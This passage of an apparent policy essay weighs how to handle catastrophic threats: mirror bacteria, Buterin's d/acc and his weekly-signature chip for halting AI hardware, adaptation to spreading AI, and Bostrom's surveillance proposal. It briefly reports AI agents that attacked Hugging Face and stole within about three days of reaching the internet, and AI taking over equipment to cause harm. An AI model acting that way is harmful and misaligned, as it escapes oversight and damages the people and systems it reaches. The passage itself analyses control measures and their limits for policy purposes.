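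The response was quick, and nearly all of it was voluntary. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists were behind the warning. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards creating mirror life but decided against it, and they believed that nobody was still trying. Several American funders said they would not support such work. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, nobody argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

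In 2026 the White House barred federal money for mirror-life research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes the policy. Institutions that break its rules can lose federal funds and be shut out of new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work, which the government hopes to regulate through Congress. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law.

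Agreement has worked so far because the conditions are unusually good. Few laboratories could even attempt the work, and a country that used the bacteria as a weapon would endanger its own farms and people. The agreement could become fragile later. If 20 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had a 1% chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. With 200 laboratories, it would be 87%. None would need bad intentions. When many people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse." Think Global Health published a similar warning that it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated attacker once the technology was feasible.

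Scientists disagree about how much mirror-life research to restrict now. The synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted by Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says that pretty much everyone opposes creating a mirror organism. The dispute is mostly over the steps towards it. Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative and distant, that a mirror bacterium might not thrive among nutrients made for ordinary life, and that a broad ban would catch promising work on mirror medicines. The second point is a reason for doubt, but nobody could safely test it by releasing a mirror bacterium. The third is a good argument for a narrow ban. A rule against making a living mirror cell would hinder medical research little if chemists could still make mirror molecules, but rules against earlier steps would hinder it more and prevent less harm.

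Mirror bacteria are therefore a counterexample to the claim that threats that must be prevented always require mass surveillance. But voluntary restraint may not be enough in 20 years. By then, governments may need to inspect certain laboratories and suppliers, and to sign a treaty so that the work doesn't move abroad.

### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks many plans to save the world give too much power to too few people. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed *d/acc*, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and acc for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack and that work without a central authority. He gives Switzerland as an example, because its mountains helped a country with very dispersed power survive among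 stronger neighbours.

Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones. Bostrom names outbreak monitoring and air filtration among those to promote, but he doubts that this is enough, because attack might permanently keep its advantage over defence. Buterin worries mainly that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. In *d/acc* (2025) he notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, though safety laws usually exempt them.

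He illustrates the alternative with a pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already everywhere, and pocket devices detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends in two months.

The epidemic formulas show how much this story assumes. Suppose the 60% neither catch the disease nor pass it on, and cleaner air cuts transmission among the rest by a share d. Then

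R = R₀ × (1 − d) × 0.4

With an R₀ of 4, filters that cut transmission by half bring R to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. With an R₀ of 5.5, the level Gopal and colleagues chose for their fast pandemic, the same filters leave R at 1.1. To bring R below 1, air cleaning would have to cut transmission by about 55%, far more than the ultraviolet lamps achieved in the care-home trial. On these assumptions, decentralised defence could plausibly stop many outbreaks, but stopping the worst would require much better equipment.

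Buterin's historical evidence also comes largely from slow threats. He writes in *My techno-optimism* that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, provided people work at it. His examples include smog and the hole in the ozone layer. People had decades to notice the damage and act in both cases, and the ozone layer is recovering because of an international treaty. This pattern cannot hold for a threat that destroys the civilisation before it can develop a fix.

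In *d/acc*, he says the most compelling objection is that superintelligent AI might be about six years away, too soon for all these defences to be ready. People would then have to slow the dangerous technology as well as speed up the protective kind. He offers two ways to slow it and prefers the milder one.

That is legal liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue its users and, because users may be too poor to pay, the companies that deploy or develop it. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do serious harm. Owners would then have a reason to secure their machines for other people's sake, which they lacked in the case of worm defences that only protected others. But liability works by making people expect a lawsuit, so it does little to restrain a military. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no court to sue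 in or money to collect.

Buterin would support the second proposal only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would create the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer computers, would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army.

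This is an unusually limited form of central control. The three bodies could stop the machines but could not choose who uses them or see what they are doing. Because all three have to sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by refusing, which makes a halt easy to start and also easy to misuse as a threat. A false alarm would cause heavy losses for everyone who depended on those machines.

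It would also respond slowly, because each machine would keep running until its current signature expired, which would take up to a week and three and a half days on average. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed about three days from reaching the internet to the first theft. A weekly signature suits AI whose abilities double every few months, but would be useless against AI that improved within hours. The chips would have to be in most of the world's data centres before the emergency, so this proposal, like Bostrom's surveillance system, has to start years ahead.

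Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. His rule of thumb is that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. A pause on large machines is useful only if people use the time to build defences.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that these controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore recommend complementing the controls with measures that reduce how much harm a given ability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

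They divide such measures by the stage at which each acts. Some help people *avoid* a harmful use, for instance by making it illegal. Others *defend* against the harmful use so that it does less damage, as secure software does during a cyberattack. The rest *remedy* damage after it occurs, for example by restoring services from backups. Many independent organisations can take these measures without waiting for one another. A society becomes more resilient as it gets better at repeatedly assessing new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

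How much adaptation can achieve depends on how quickly it happens. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of an ability in the most advanced models and its spread to many users. She argues that governments should use this period to prepare, since they can't expect to prevent its spread permanently.

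The buffer would help more in some fields than in others. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in a few months. That is enough time for many urgent software repairs, but far too little to design and distribute respirators for every essential worker, or to improve the air in most buildings. Those measures have to begin before a model shows the dangerous ability. Adaptation helps least against harms that nobody can remedy, such as a mirror bacterium established in the wild.

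*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches for biological threats. Its framework includes prevention, detection, response, resilience and *attribution*, which means working out who was responsible for an attack. Attribution is meant partly as a deterrent. A state that expects to be identified, and expects its attack to achieve little, has good reasons not to attack. These reasons may not deter the people Bostrom worries about most, who would accept their own destruction.

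### The cost of putting a threat in the wrong class

People who think a threat must be prevented, when it could be answered after it starts, may accept controls they don't need. The American policy that bars funding for mirror life also shows how this can happen. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects that it suspected of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties such as greater ability to spread. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to Huxiu, the suspensions continue under the new rules, and some of the halted work was on antibodies. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky experiments, says the vaguely worded policy could be too lax or too strict.

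Unnecessary control can also create a need for control by slowing the response to a threat. If restrictions delay research on treatments for a disease, doctors will take longer to respond to it, and a threat they could have answered after it started may become one that must be prevented.

The opposite mistake is to do nothing about a threat that must be prevented, because everyone expects to deal with it later. Scientists came closer to making this mistake with mirror life than with most dangers. They had been working towards it as an ordinary research goal, and if they had not stopped to ask what a release would do, the first serious discussion might have come after someone had made the first mirror cell.

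Experts can be confidently wrong in either direction. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists calculated a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not add to the yield. Before the first nuclear test, others had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead of that one.

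As with a missile warning, comparing the harm from needless control with the harm from failing to prevent a catastrophe favours control, even if the chance of catastrophe is small. That reasoning works for a ban on making one organism, because a government can lift the ban if the fears turn out to be mistaken.

Surveillance of everyone is harder to justify as a precaution, because it might also be a permanent mistake. Buterin warns in *My techno-optimism* that a dictatorship with modern AI could watch its people so closely that no opposition could ever organise. Suppose a surveillance system lowered the chance of a devastating attack this century from 5% to 2%, but raised the chance of a dictatorship that nobody could remove from 1% to 5%. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it, even if the threat were real. Nobody knows the true figures, which is a reason to prefer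 narrow controls that expire unless renewed. Defences in place, such as clean air and secure software, have the further advantage of being useful whether a threat can be answered after it starts or must be prevented.

### The civil-liberties objection

Bostrom accepts much of the case against the system he describes. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and claims only to have identified one reason in favour of the system.

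He suggests building the system in advance but hardly using it until a threat appears. Critics object that merely having the system is dangerous. He quotes one of them, Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such an architecture "would be difficult to dismantle, and prove too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

Bostrom answers that engineers could design the system to work only with permission from several independent parties and to reveal only the information each decision requires. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic after an attack, and that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting if the danger is great enough.

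The second answer is plausible because frightened governments tend to take powers quickly. But it would justify almost any system that its supporters thought better than one a future government would build, and a careful system could also make that later one easier to build. The third answer depends on probabilities like those in the example above, which nobody can estimate well.

The first answer is the most practical, but it conflicts with the system's purpose. Several independent parties would need time to meet and examine the evidence before approving each search, and Bostrom wants the system for emergencies that may leave only hours. The parties could save time by approving whole categories of search in advance, but then they would no longer check the individual cases where abuse is most likely. Supplier checks largely avoid this conflict, because a company can hold a suspicious order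 for a week while people examine it, and the buyer can't use the DNA until it arrives.
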